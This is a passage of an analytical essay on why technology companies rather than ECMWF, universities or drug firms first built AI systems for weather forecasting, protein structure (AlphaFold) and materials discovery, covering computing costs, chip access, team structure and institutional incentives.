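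The first team also needed much more computing for trials than its successors did. A group that reads the first team's paper can skip most of the failed trials and may find savings that the first team missed. FourCastNeXt reached an accuracy similar to FourCastNet's with four V100s in about 35 hours. After adjusting for chip speed, this is 140 GPU-hours against 3,072, or about 95% less. The computing needed for trials can therefore help explain why a company got there first, but it doesn't imply that others would need a company's budget to follow.

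Pretraining is another way to share computing, because a group that starts from a pretrained model can skip the long training run and most of the trials behind it. Bodnar and colleagues adapted Aurora to each new task with a small team in four to eight weeks, including data preparation. The pretrained model outperformed one trained from scratch by an average of 54% on air pollution and 25% on weather at 0.1° resolution.

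### Computing that makes data

Some projects also have to compute their training data, which adds a third term:

*C* = *F* + Σᵢ *Tᵢ* + *D*

For the weather models *D* was close to zero, because ECMWF had already done the computing for ERA5. For AlphaFold 2 it was modest, and came from the 355,993 predictions made by the preliminary network. With the code DeepMind later released, one V100 needs about a minute for a protein of typical length, so the predictions would take roughly 250 GPU-days. The slower software of 2020 would have needed more, and the searches for related sequences took additional time on ordinary processors. The total was probably still less than the computing used to train the six networks.

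For GNoME, *D* was very large because DFT had to confirm each of its 2.2 million reported structures. That count is a minimum, since it leaves out the candidates that failed. If one calculation takes 20 core-hours (20 hours on one processor core), which is plausible for a small crystal, the total is at least 44 million core-hours. A university department with 500 cores would need ten years to do that. The same department would need about six and a half weeks for the 27,500 calculations that Pandey and colleagues used for their similar network in 2021.

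The figure of 20 core-hours could easily be wrong by several times, but this wouldn't change the ratio between the two projects. DeepMind ran at least 80 times as many calculations, which fits the common explanation well. Even so, a national laboratory that set aside 100,000 cores could have finished the 44 million core-hours in under three weeks. The Materials Project already ran on such machines, though it shared them with other American researchers.

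### Who can get the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In a separate analysis, it estimates that OpenAI alone was using 10% to 15% of the world's operating supply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. One hour of that spending, about $4.5 million, is more than the cost of the most expensive entry in the Aurora table.

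Chip ownership overstates the disadvantage of university groups, because cloud companies rent out many of their chips. Keisler, for example, trained on a GPU in Google's cloud. But a university group may not have the money to rent, and the shortage shows in academic work. *FourCastNeXt*, written two years after FourCastNet came out, warns that many researchers "will be unable to access any A100 GPUs". For *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training*, researchers had both A100s and the newer H100s, but mostly ran each FourCastNet experiment only once because repeats would have used too much computing and energy. FourCastNet was among the systems in this group that needed the least computing to train. Without repeat runs, researchers have trouble telling whether a change to the network helped. DeepMind could train the same version of AlphaFold 2 three times to find out.

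Governments have begun to offer researchers more computing. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource since January 2024, giving researchers free time on public supercomputers and on services that companies donate. In 2025 the foundation began looking for an organisation to run a permanent version. Britain opened the full Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which has 5,448 NVIDIA chips, in July 2025. Two months later, Germany's Jülich centre inaugurated JUPITER, which has about 24,000 chips of the same type. The European Union paid for part of JUPITER and gives researchers time on it through its EuroHPC programme.

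These machines are much smaller than the largest private ones. Epoch AI estimates that the biggest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has the computing power of 700,000 H100s. JUPITER has about 3% as much and Isambard-AI less than 1%. At 30% utilisation, a run the size of Grok 4's would occupy all of Isambard-AI for almost ten years. Aurora's pretraining would take about two and a half hours on the same machine, even if each of the machine's chips were no faster than an A100. Public machines of this size could easily handle any of the final runs in the table, though they are far too small to train the largest general models.

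Getting enough time for the trials may be harder. Researchers usually apply for a fixed amount of computing for a stated project and share the machine with hundreds of other groups. This suits a team that already knows which model it wants to train, but one still looking for the right design can't predict how many trials it will need. A company can let such a team keep running trials.

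## Team structure and engineering in the AlphaFold project

DeepMind's AlphaFold team had about four years to try ideas, and most of them didn't work. If companies led because of the people they hired and how those people worked together, that should be easiest to see in this project. It is also unusually well documented. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, has described the failures as well as the successes. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who entered his own model in the 2018 contest, wrote long accounts of both of DeepMind's wins.

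### The 2018 system

By 2018, many of the best methods for finding a protein's shape compared the protein with its evolutionary relatives and used a neural network to predict which pairs of its amino acids, called residues, lie within about 8 ångströms of each other. A second program then searched for a shape that fitted these "contacts".

The first AlphaFold predicted distances between residues instead of contacts. For each pair, its network divided the range from 2 to 22 ångströms into 64 bins and gave a probability for each. These probabilities distinguish 9 ångströms from 20, which a contact prediction treats alike, and also show how certain the network is. The network had 21 million parameters and learned from roughly 29,000 proteins, according to *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction*.

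The team turned the probabilities into a potential, a function that is low for likely shapes and high for unlikely ones. For a shape *x* in which residues *i* and *j* are a distance *d*ᵢⱼ apart, its main part is

*V*(*x*) = −Σᵢ﹤ⱼ [ln *P*(*d*ᵢⱼ) − ln *P*ref(*d*ᵢⱼ)]

Here *P* is the network's probability of a given distance for this pair in this protein. *P*ref, the "reference state", is the probability of that distance in proteins generally.

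Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.30 that two residues are about 8 ångströms apart and 0.02 that they are about 16 apart, while the reference probabilities are 0.02 and 0.06. The pair adds −ln(0.30/0.02) = −2.7 to *V* at 8 ångströms and −ln(0.02/0.06) = +1.1 at 16, so minimising *V* pulls the residues towards the shorter distance. If the network has learned nothing about a pair, *P* equals *P*ref and the pair adds zero at every distance. Without the reference state, *V* would pull such a pair towards the most common distance in proteins.

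A protein with 300 residues has 44,850 pairs, and their pulls conflict. AlphaFold looked for the best compromise by gradient descent. It calculated how *V* changes with each angle *θ* in the protein's backbone, then turned every angle slightly in the direction that lowers *V*, and repeated this many times:

*θ* ← *θ* − *η* ∂*V*/∂*θ*

The step size is *η*. The team used L-BFGS, a faster method related to this basic rule. The full potential also had a term for likely backbone angles and another that kept atoms from overlapping. The overlap term came from Rosetta, software that originated in David Baker's academic group.

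*AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018) describes how DeepMind's team began with the conventional approach of assembling a structure from fragments, then discovered halfway through the contest that the simpler method of gradient descent worked just as well. AlQuraishi also thought that the reference state had made a large difference, but this may have been wrong, because a later review, *Deep Learning in Proteomics*, reports that removing it reduced performance only slightly.

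### How close the academic groups were

Jinbo Xu, at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, had shown in 2016 that deep learning could greatly improve contact prediction. A few weeks before the 2018 results came out, Xu posted a paper describing a method that predicted distances too, and some competitors expected his group to win. AlQuraishi believed Xu and DeepMind had reached the idea independently.

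| Group | What the network predicted for each pair | Method of building the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Yang Zhang's | Contact or no contact | I-TASSER, a sophisticated folding program |
| Jinbo Xu's | Probabilities of distances, of which it used only the likeliest | CNS, a simple folding program |
| DeepMind's | Probabilities of distances, all of which it used | Gradient descent on the potential |

Zhang's group came second. AlQuraishi thought that a method combining Xu's better information about distances with Zhang's better way of building a structure might have rivalled AlphaFold.

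Other groups were also extending contact prediction to distances. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* lists three entrants that had done so by 2018: AlphaFold, Xu's RaptorX-Contact, and DMPfold, from David Jones's group at University College London. Jones also co-authored the first AlphaFold paper, so DeepMind had the help of one of the field's experienced academics. In *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*, another academic team named finer distance predictions and gradient descent among its next steps.

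The hardest proteins in CASP are those with no similar known structure to copy. AlphaFold produced high-accuracy structures for 24 of 43 such domains (sections of a protein that fold as a unit), according to *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies*. It did better overall than any other group, but had the best prediction for only about a third of the targets.

### Half ideas, half engineering

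CASP's main score, GDT_TS, is the average of four percentages. If *P*₁ is the percentage of residues that a prediction places within 1 ångström of their measured positions, and so on,

GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

A prediction with 60% of residues within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 100% within 8 would score 82.5. AlQuraishi's rule of thumb is that a random guess scores about 20, a roughly correct overall shape scores about 50, and a structure with nearly all its details right scores more than 90.

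AlQuraishi compared AlphaFold's 2018 gain with the usual rise in the best average score from one contest to the next between 2012 and 2016, and found it was about 1.8 times as large. Zhang's group had improved by almost exactly the usual amount, and AlphaFold added nearly as much again. AlQuraishi warned that the baseline came from only a few contests. Academic groups had made an equally large absolute gain in 2016 that did not make headlines.

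AlQuraishi, an experienced competitor, attributed about half of AlphaFold's improvement to simple ideas, such as using the whole distribution of distances, and about half to the engineering of the network. This split is his impression, and nobody has measured it. The two halves are also hard to separate. The ideas look simple because the team had already tried and discarded more complicated ones, and he doubted that the team would have found the simple ones without the people and computing to test ideas quickly.

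On this evidence, DeepMind's main effect in 2018 was to bring the field's progress forward, probably by about one contest, or two years. Its group of around ten researchers, most of them machine learning specialists, did this on their first attempt, but with ideas that several academic groups were close to having.

### Dead ends on the way to AlphaFold 2

When the project started, DeepMind had recently beaten the best Go players with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its own moves. Some of the early protein work used this method and energy minimisation, but Jumper later considered both mistakes, according to TBPN's *AlphaFold creator John Jumper on turning a 50-year biology challenge* (2025). A second strand of the project began at an internal hackathon, where a few employees searched online for grand challenges in biology.

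After building the first AlphaFold, the team deliberately stopped using evolutionary data for a while. In his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, Jumper (2024) says the team did this because it wanted to learn how to build physics into a network and needed to break away from a system it had already tuned heavily.

By about October 2018, two months before the contest's results conference, Jumper's team had a network that produced a three-dimensional structure directly. When given the first AlphaFold's distance predictions, the network scored about 2 GDT points worse than the published system. A team that needed a paper or a contest entry might well have dropped it. Jumper's team took the result as a sign that "end-to-end" prediction would work, with one network learning every step from sequence to structure. The team then redesigned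 how the network used evolutionary data, and this part was better than the earlier work almost immediately.

DeepMind planned in six-month cycles. *Inside DeepMind's four-year mission to solve one of biology's greatest challenges* (Williams, 2020) reports that the first half of each cycle usually brought no improvement. "Some despair would set in, every single time," Jumper told Williams. Then one idea would work, several others would follow, and the score would rise before levelling off again for about three months.

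In Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), Jumper said that a machine learning researcher who is wrong nine times out of ten is very productive. At one point, AlphaFold's network processed pairs of residues with both attention, which lets every position use information from every other, and convolutions, which combine neighbouring values as in image recognition. Someone removed the convolutions without replacing them, and the smaller network was more accurate.

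General methods were not enough by themselves either. In *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, a June 2025 talk to startup founders, Jumper recalled that replacing the earlier convolutional network with a transformer left the results about the same. The large gains came from combining ideas from the transformer with many others, and from much experimentation. In weather forecasting, by contrast, Keisler needed fairly few changes to a published design.

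By autumn 2019 AlphaFold's results were so good that the team suspected a mistake and repeatedly checked for one. In March 2020 DeepMind published predicted structures for proteins of the new coronavirus. Within a month, an outside computational biologist alarmed the team by writing that one of the structures contradicted a 2006 experiment in three ways. The team spent another month trying and failing to make AlphaFold agree with the experiment. The measurements turned out to be right, but researchers had misinterpreted them, and AlphaFold's structure was almost entirely correct.

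### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 first builds a multiple sequence alignment, a table that lines up the sequences of the protein and its relatives so that matching residues fall in the same column. The first AlphaFold reduced this table to statistics about pairs of columns before passing it to the network, while AlphaFold 2's network works on the sequences themselves. AlphaFold 2 can also use a few similar structures as templates where they exist.

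The network keeps two large tables of numbers. One has an entry for every residue in every aligned sequence. The other, the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of residues in the target protein and comes to encode their relative positions. A stack of 48 blocks, which DeepMind named the Evoformer, repeatedly updates both tables.

The main operation is attention. For each position *i*, the network calculates a list of numbers *q*ᵢ (the query), another *k*ᵢ (the key) and a third *v*ᵢ (the value). In simplified form, the weight that position *i* gives to position *j* within one sequence is

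*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*c* + *b*ᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*c* + *b*ᵢₘ)

where *c* is the length of the query and key lists. The position's update is the weighted sum Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ. An ordinary transformer uses much the same formula. AlphaFold 2 adds *b*ᵢⱼ, which comes from the pair representation, so residues that seem to be close together in the folded protein can exchange more information even when they are far apart along the chain.

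Each block also passes information in the other direction, from the alignment to the pair representation. For every pair of residues, it multiplies the numbers in their two alignment columns and adds up the results across all the sequences, which carries over signs that the two residues evolved together.

Another set of operations reflects the triangle inequality. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. AlphaFold 2 updates each pair of residues using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to, which makes this rule easy to learn but doesn't enforce it.

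This design also reduces computation. A stretch of 256 residues has 65,536 ordered pairs, so comparing every pair with every other would require about 4.3 billion operations. Comparing each pair only with the 256 that share a particular residue requires about 17 million.

The second stage, the structure module, turns these tables into a shape. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece with its own position and orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and turns them into place over eight rounds. A real protein is a connected chain, but the module lets the chain break along the way so that all the pieces can move at once. The first AlphaFold kept the chain connected, like a robot arm with hundreds of joints, so turning one joint moved everything beyond it.

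Inside this module, "invariant point attention" gives more weight to residues that lie near each other in the provisional structure, and works the same way however the whole protein is turned. To calculate the network's error during training, the team lined up the predicted and true structures on one residue at a time, measured how far the atoms were from their true positions, capped each distance at a maximum, and averaged the results over all the residues. Jumper considers this one of the early breakthroughs.

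AlphaFold 2 feeds its result back into the start of the network and runs the network again, up to three times, which the team called recycling. This gives the network more chances to correct its prediction without adding parameters, and Jumper recalls that the team used it partly because they were running out of memory. Jumper and colleagues could watch predictions develop by reading out a structure after every block. The right structure for one bacterial protein appeared within the first few blocks, but for the coronavirus protein ORF8 the network rearranged the structure many times and needed nearly its full depth.

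### The 2020 result and which parts mattered

AlphaFold 2's median score in the 2020 contest was 92.4. It had the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, according to AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), and only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that it usually scored over 80 on the hardest proteins, while the second-best predictions scored below 60. During the contest, an assessor said that AlphaFold 2's team had either nearly solved the problem or cheated.

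In 2018, AlQuraishi did not expect scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s. If that forecast was reasonable, DeepMind saved closer to a decade, compared with two years for the first AlphaFold.

The team removed ideas one at a time and retrained the network to find out which were responsible for the improvement. It also removed sequence databases from the finished system. The table combines results from the 2021 paper with figures that Jumper gave in his talk and interview. Most of the losses are small compared with AlphaFold 2's roughly 30-point improvement over the first AlphaFold.

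| Change | Loss in GDT points |
|---|---|
| Remove invariant point attention | 2 to 3 |
| Replace the aligned sequences with pairwise statistics | 1 to 2 |
| Remove invariant point attention and recycling together | 12 to 15 |
| Remove the Big Fantastic Database from the sequence search | 0.4 |
| Remove another database, MGnify | 0.7 |
| Remove both databases | 6.1 |

In both cases, removing two things together hurt performance far more than removing either database or the special attention alone. Jumper explains the network result by saying that the team had solved most problems in two ways, because two solutions worked a little better than one. The databases overlap because AlphaFold 2 needs about 30 related sequences to work well, and for many unusual proteins either database could supply them.

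Removing invariant point attention eliminated less than a tenth of AlphaFold 2's gain. This component supplied equivariance, the property of treating a molecule the same way however it is turned. Many machine learning researchers credited AlphaFold 2's success to equivariance, which was then a fashionable topic, but these results undermine that explanation. AlphaFold 2 remained well ahead of its predecessor even after the most damaging removal. Jumper compared its many moderate improvements to "18 doubles" instead of one or two home runs.

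AlphaFold had no single decisive idea, which helps explain why it came from a general-purpose AI laboratory. An academic group could have discovered invariant point attention, published it and gained two or three points. Gaining the other 27 or so required combining many moderate improvements in one system and making them work together.

### What the team got from the same data

AlphaFold 2's gain in accuracy over the first AlphaFold did not come from more experimental structures. It trained on structures released by 30 April 2018, the spring in which the first AlphaFold entered the CASP13 contest. It also learned from its own confident predictions, but the network that made them was trained on the public archive.

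Jumper prefers to measure the value of the team's research by a later experiment, in which AlQuraishi's laboratory retrained AlphaFold 2 on small parts of the data. He said in his 2025 talk that AlphaFold 2, trained on 1% of the available structures, was at least as accurate as the first AlphaFold. He concluded that the team's research had helped as much as a hundredfold increase in data would have.

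The figure may be too high. Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that the 1% was about 15,000 structures, but that is about a tenth of the roughly 140,000 then available. If so, the gain would be about tenfold. The experiment also doesn't show how the first AlphaFold would have done with a hundred times more data. Still, even a tenfold gain would have been very valuable in a field where experimenters add only about 12,000 structures a year.

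### Research engineers and a shared goal

AlQuraishi changed his mind about the balance between ideas and engineering when DeepMind published the full method. AlQuraishi (2021), in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, calls it a work of art with many conceptual innovations that owed nothing to computing power. He estimated that academic researchers would have needed at least five or six years to achieve the same. Soon after the contest he had said ten, and a friend had said two, which gives some idea of how uncertain such estimates are. (He had also reviewed the paper for the journal, so he knew it unusually well.)

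AlQuraishi found that careful software engineering had limited the computing AlphaFold needed. He had expected DeepMind to use raw computing power on problems that others would have to solve cleverly. For example, the team trained the network mostly on stretches of up to 256 residues, yet it can handle proteins of more than 2,000. He thought that universities would find this engineering skill harder to copy than the hardware.

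Research engineers write and speed up the software, manage the data and make large training runs reliable, and they understand the research well enough to change it. In 2018 AlQuraishi described engineers on competitive pay as "almost entirely absent from academic labs". At DeepMind they were a large part of the project. The 2021 AlphaFold paper credits 13 people with developing the network and its training, and 13 with developing the data, analysis and prediction systems, with only two people on both lists.

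Academic careers make this division of labour difficult. A doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher needs papers under their own name and usually leaves after a few years, often just as they have become good at the work. DeepMind's staff were professionals who stayed in the job, had little administration to do and could work towards one result. Nineteen of the paper's 34 authors share credit as equal contributors, which would do little for most of them in a university job search.

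Frequent sharing of results probably helped too, though there is less evidence for it. AlQuraishi presumed that DeepMind's researchers exchanged findings very regularly, while academic rivals tended to keep theirs private until each contest ended. Nobody on the team seems to have described the routine in detail, but the tests in which one person's deletion improved everyone's network are consistent with frequent sharing.

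AlQuraishi thought the individuals mattered more than these organisational advantages. He objected to people treating the team as an "amorphous blob", and thought different people, even at DeepMind, would probably have produced a different outcome. Jumper had an unusual combination of skills. He had studied physics, worked at a company that simulated proteins on custom chips, and turned to machine learning during his doctorate because he no longer had access to those chips. When he joined AlphaFold in 2017, he was one of only two members with a background in biology. He told Williams that his colleagues had mostly become structural biologists after a year or more of treating proteins as a computing problem.

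### The cost of hiring such a team

According to Williams, DeepMind had a reputation for hiring new PhD graduates on starting salaries of £250,000. British universities paid new postdoctoral researchers several times less. AlQuraishi predicted in 2018 that the most ambitious people in protein structure would start looking to DeepMind for jobs, and wrote that younger academics had to ask whether staying in the field was wise. There was some similar movement in weather forecasting, where Jonathan Weyn worked on early academic models before joining Microsoft.

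The AlphaFold team's salary bill was high for a university but low for a national research programme. If all 20 people on the team in 2020 had earned £250,000 a year for four years, the total would have been £20 million, or about $26 million. Some probably earned more, but the team was smaller at first. Computing and offices would add to the bill. The 12,000 new structures that experimenters determine each year cost about $1.2 billion, at the usual estimate of $100,000 each. Four years of salaries for the AlphaFold team would be about 2% of that annual cost.

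Governments could have afforded a team like AlphaFold's, and the obstacle was more likely how they spend research money. A university can't easily pay a young engineer more than the professor who runs the laboratory, and a typical grant supports a few people for a few years. A public funder that wanted a similar team would probably have had to set up a separate organisation with its own pay scales.

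### Would any well-funded, focused team have done?

Few of the advantages AlQuraishi lists are specific to a company that develops general AI. A research institute could also hire engineers, give them permanent jobs and set them one goal. He suggested using this "fast and focused" approach on other problems, perhaps in climate science. Baker's academic group adopted part of it after the 2020 contest. According to the BBVA Foundation, Baker heard Jumper outline the ideas behind AlphaFold 2 and began weekly meetings where his group systematically worked through different ideas. RoseTTAFold followed within months. This shows that a university group can work this way, though Baker's group had the great advantage of knowing that the problem could be solved.

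Money and focus aren't sufficient. D. E. Shaw Research, the private company where Jumper worked before his doctorate, had engineers, long-term funding and custom chips for simulating proteins. The comparison is inexact because the company concentrated on how proteins move, which is a different and in some ways harder problem. Still, this well-equipped team devoted to proteins had chosen physics simulation, while the solution to structure prediction came from machine learning.

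DeepMind's general AI work gave the AlphaFold team expertise, software support and recruits that a new institute would have struggled to assemble. David Silver and Oriol Vinyals, who had led DeepMind's Go and StarCraft systems, contributed technical advice and ideas. The AlphaFold paper thanks the Google teams behind TensorFlow, JAX and XLA, the software AlphaFold ran on. Anyone could download these tools, but few groups could ask their developers for help. DeepMind could also hire researchers who wanted to work on AI in general and had never thought about proteins.

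I think the AlphaFold project needed a focused team with first-rate machine-learning researchers and engineers, and in 2018 a general AI developer was by far the easiest place to assemble one. This doesn't mean that only such a company could have done it. The explanation also applies less well to the other systems, since the Pangu-Weather and GNoME papers each had six authors and Keisler worked alone. A large, closely coordinated team seems to matter most when no existing design comes close to working and the solution needs many separate improvements.

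Protein structure prediction also suited this way of working because it had a clear question, plenty of data and a trusted score. AlQuraishi thought that such teams are good at answering questions but poor at finding them, and that finding the right question is the interesting part of most biology. He also saw a drawback in the speed. Over ten years, several laboratories would probably have published many of the same ideas, along with others that DeepMind never considered, and some would have been useful for different problems. DeepMind published one finished design and said much less about the approaches it had abandoned.

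## Why scientific institutes and drug companies did not move first

ECMWF had most of what the companies had, and it had the idea first. In 2018 two of its scientists published the first paper on replacing a whole medium-range forecasting model, which predicts the weather several days ahead, with a neural network. Keisler and NVIDIA released their models more than three years later.

### ECMWF's first attempt

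In *Challenges and design choices for global weather and climate models*, Dueben and Bauer (2018) described what they called a toy model. They reduced ERA5 to a grid of 1,860 points, six degrees apart, and kept a single quantity that tracks large-scale pressure patterns. They trained a neural network on about 67,000 hourly maps to predict how the pattern would change over the next hour, and repeated that step to make longer forecasts.

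The best version calculated the change at each point from the nine-by-nine block of points around it. Over five days it did better than assuming the weather would stay the same, and at first it also beat ECMWF's physics-based model run at a very coarse resolution. But adding temperature didn't improve the forecasts, chequerboard patterns appeared near the poles in some versions, and no version stayed stable for more than two weeks.

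Dueben and Bauer concluded that such models would struggle to compete with conventional ones beyond the short range. One reason was the time step. Their network did badly when they asked it to jump six hours or a day at once, and much better with hourly steps. Conventional models have a similar limit, because weather crosses a small grid box sooner than a large one. They therefore expected the longest workable step to shrink in proportion to the grid spacing:

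Δ*t* ≈ 1 hour × (grid spacing / 6°)

For a quarter-degree grid like GraphCast's, this gives a time step of 2.5 minutes, so a ten-day forecast would take 5,760 steps. ERA5 could not have supplied training data for such short steps because it has only one map an hour. GraphCast needed 40 steps of six hours. Dueben and Bauer had considered avoiding short steps with a network that connects distant places within one step, but they thought it would need too much data and become too complex. GraphCast's long links connect distant places in roughly this way.

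They also expected a competitive model to need at least as many variables as a conventional one, which can have a billion. Keisler's model had about five million and still beat the main US government model.

Dueben, who became ECMWF's coordinator for machine learning, was still doubtful two years later. *Machine Learning for weather predictions at ECMWF* (Dueben, 2020) asked whether neural networks could replace the entire forecast system and answered "Unlikely", because the simulations were unstable, nobody knew how to make them more complex, and there were only about 40 years of data. Another slide said that machine learning found it hard to compete because "our models are astonishing!" The 40 years of data turned out to be enough, since the companies' models learned from roughly the same period.

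Some of his colleagues were probably more sceptical. In *Machine Learning at the ECMWF*, another set of slides, Dueben described the "conservative domain scientist" as someone who sees machine learning as "a wave passing by". His own forecast for the next ten years ranged from no lasting effect to the replacement of conventional models.

### What ECMWF did instead

In January 2021 ECMWF published *Machine learning at ECMWF*, a ten-year roadmap. The centre's staff mainly wanted to use neural networks inside the existing system, to process satellite data, correct the physics-based model's biases and imitate its slower components. With help from NVIDIA, they had already built a network that imitated the model's radiation calculations about ten times faster, but it made the forecasts worse.

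The roadmap has 13 milestones, such as acquiring GPUs, running training courses and publishing test datasets. None concerns replacing the forecast model, but ECMWF left out all scientific milestones because it thought nobody could credibly schedule a breakthrough. The appendix, which is more informative, lists full replacement as one of about 25 research projects, with a different type of grid as the next thing to try. In *Stratégie 2021–2030 du CEPMMT*, the French edition of its strategy, ECMWF set a larger goal of ensemble forecasts at a resolution of 3 to 4 km.

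The roadmap nonetheless anticipated some later developments. It suggested graph neural networks for handling grids on a sphere, a year before Keisler used one. It also described networks with many millions of parameters that would take the three-dimensional state of the whole atmosphere as input.

In its 2025 history, ECMWF wrote that weather centres had treated replacing physics-based models entirely with AI as a "testbed and scientific playground" until 2022. Chantry and colleagues explained that ECMWF had held back because AI models had at best matched very coarse physics-based ones, so operational use looked unlikely and the work was "not a wise investment of ECMWF resources".

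Some of this caution came from ECMWF's responsibility to the national weather services that rely on its forecasts. Those forecasts matter most in extreme weather, when lives are at stake. A network trained to reduce its average error tends to underestimate extremes, and it has few examples of them to learn from. It may also violate physical laws, such as the conservation of mass. According to the roadmap, meteorologists also distrusted black boxes, and machine-learning tools often depended on the individual scientists who had built them. A service that has to produce forecasts every day can't easily accept that dependence. The worry about extremes proved correct when Pangu-Weather later underestimated the strength of cyclones.

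These are reasons not to rely on an AI model, but ECMWF could have built one without relying on it. Suppose three researchers had worked on the problem for three years, at a total cost of €1 million and with a one-in-twenty chance of success. The project would have made sense if success was worth more than €20 million, about a quarter of the price of ECMWF's new supercomputer. The cost and the odds are guesses, but a model that forecasts better and uses about a thousandth of the energy was probably worth that much.

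ECMWF did make one small investment by helping to create WeatherBench. The roadmap described shared test problems like WeatherBench as the quickest route to new methods. That may have been right, though the best methods came from companies.

### Academic biology and the two-year contest

Protein science had no single organisation like ECMWF that could have decided to build the system. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi estimated that dozens of academic groups, with perhaps a few hundred researchers, were working on structure prediction. About ten people at DeepMind had beaten them all, which he called "a serious indictment of academic science".

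AlQuraishi put part of the blame on CASP, the field's prediction contest. Groups guarded their discoveries until the results came out, so the field shared its best ideas only once every two years, while machine-learning researchers did so every few months. He thought that existing academic methods could have rivalled the first AlphaFold if combined, and that secrecy had helped to keep them apart. The field had come to depend on CASP when prediction barely worked and few researchers knew how to keep test proteins out of their training data. AlQuraishi wanted groups to publish more often, release their code and test their methods on shared datasets such as his own ProteinNet. He still wanted to keep CASP as the stricter test, and accepted that DeepMind's results would have been far less convincing without it.

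Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because much of the material was already public for anyone who wanted to combine it. Xu's slides from the 2018 contest describe a network that gave probabilities for 25 ranges of distance, each half an ångström wide. They also list earlier publications on related ideas by his own group and others.

DeepMind wasn't especially open either. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi complained that DeepMind's 2020 presentation "barely resembled a methods talk". But its team was large enough for members to learn a great deal from each other while telling outsiders very little. A university group of five loses much more by keeping its ideas to itself.

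Researchers need papers under their own names, which made it hard to form a larger group. They also find it hard to publish a second solution to a problem once someone has solved it. Still, AlQuraishi did not want to turn universities into copies of DeepMind, because universities have students to train.

### What drug companies stood to gain

AlQuraishi was harsher about drug companies. They employed hundreds of thousands of people, and he thought protein structure mattered far more to their business than to Google's. For some families of proteins, their private collections of structures rivalled or exceeded the Protein Data Bank. Yet they did almost no research on prediction methods and concentrated on the proteins that mattered for particular drugs. He asked readers to imagine a drug company beating every technology company at image recognition while the technology companies hardly noticed.

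The private collections were probably less useful than they sound. A drug company may measure the same protein many times with different candidate drugs attached, whereas AlphaFold needed examples of as many kinds of protein as possible. Pooling the collections might have helped, but each company would have had to show its competitors what it was working on.

The industry also had harder problems. In Chemistry World's *Why AlphaFold won’t revolutionise drug discovery*, Derek Lowe, a drug-industry chemist, called AlphaFold's success impressive but complained that some headline writers had misunderstood it. By 2020 AlQuraishi largely agreed that it would not revolutionise drug discovery in the short term. Most of the cost of a new drug comes after the early stage in which chemists use protein structures, so getting structures instantly would not change the economics much. Chemists also usually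 need the protein's shape with a drug attached, and in finer detail than AlphaFold 2 could give. AlQuraishi still thought drug companies should have done the research, mainly because it would have attracted talented people in machine learning.

Google's experience suggests that the drug companies' calculation was reasonable. It made AlphaFold widely available for free and gained prestige but little direct revenue, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. A drug company that gave away such a system would have helped its competitors as much as itself, while keeping it secret would have given the company an advantage in only one early stage of its work. Alphabet, Google's parent company, may still earn money from the research through Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company it launched to build on AlphaFold.

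### Why the technology companies did it

DeepMind first tested its methods on games and then looked for a scientific problem to apply them to, whereas a structural biologist starts with proteins and looks for a method. After its Go program beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Demis Hassabis felt that the techniques were "mature enough" for science, as he recalled in the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Scientific American that DeepMind chose protein structure because it could show success or failure "in a clean way", to itself as well as to the world.

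AlQuraishi thought publicity mattered too, because DeepMind had run media campaigns for all its major projects. In his view, DeepMind's main value to Google was as a centre of talent whose ideas fed into the rest of the company. A famous scientific result helps to recruit talented people even if it never makes a profit.

NVIDIA and Huawei had a more direct commercial interest in weather, because a weather service that switches to AI models might buy NVIDIA's chips or Huawei's cloud services. This is an inference from what the companies sell, as neither seems to have given it as a reason.

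The companies also risked less by failing. Nobody relied on NVIDIA for storm warnings, and a poor result for DeepMind in 2018 would have attracted little attention. But ECMWF would have had to justify a failed project to the governments that fund the centre.

### How many problems are like this?

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) said a suitable problem should have a vast number of possible solutions, a clear measure to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he added that a solution should have a huge impact, ideally by opening up new branches of research.

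The condition about possible solutions seems less important than the others. It describes Go well, but GraphCast succeeded with just decades of data and a clear measure of error, without searching through possible forecasts for the best one.

Hassabis told Manyika that "a lot of problems fit that description". AlQuraishi was less optimistic in 2020 and expected DeepMind to run out of suitable problems quickly as it moved beyond single proteins. The last four rows of the table follow his assessment.

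| Problem | Data | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of a single protein | About 170,000 measured structures | CASP's blind test |
| Weather up to ten days ahead | Decades of hourly maps | The weather that follows |
| Shape of several proteins joined together | Perhaps a tenth as much as for single proteins | A category in CASP |
| Binding of small molecules to proteins | Scattered, unrepresentative and often private | Measured cases, which cover only part of the problem |
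| What a protein does | Some, such as lists of enzyme types | Depends on the definition of function |
| How a protein folds, step by step | Almost none from experiments | None that is clear-cut |

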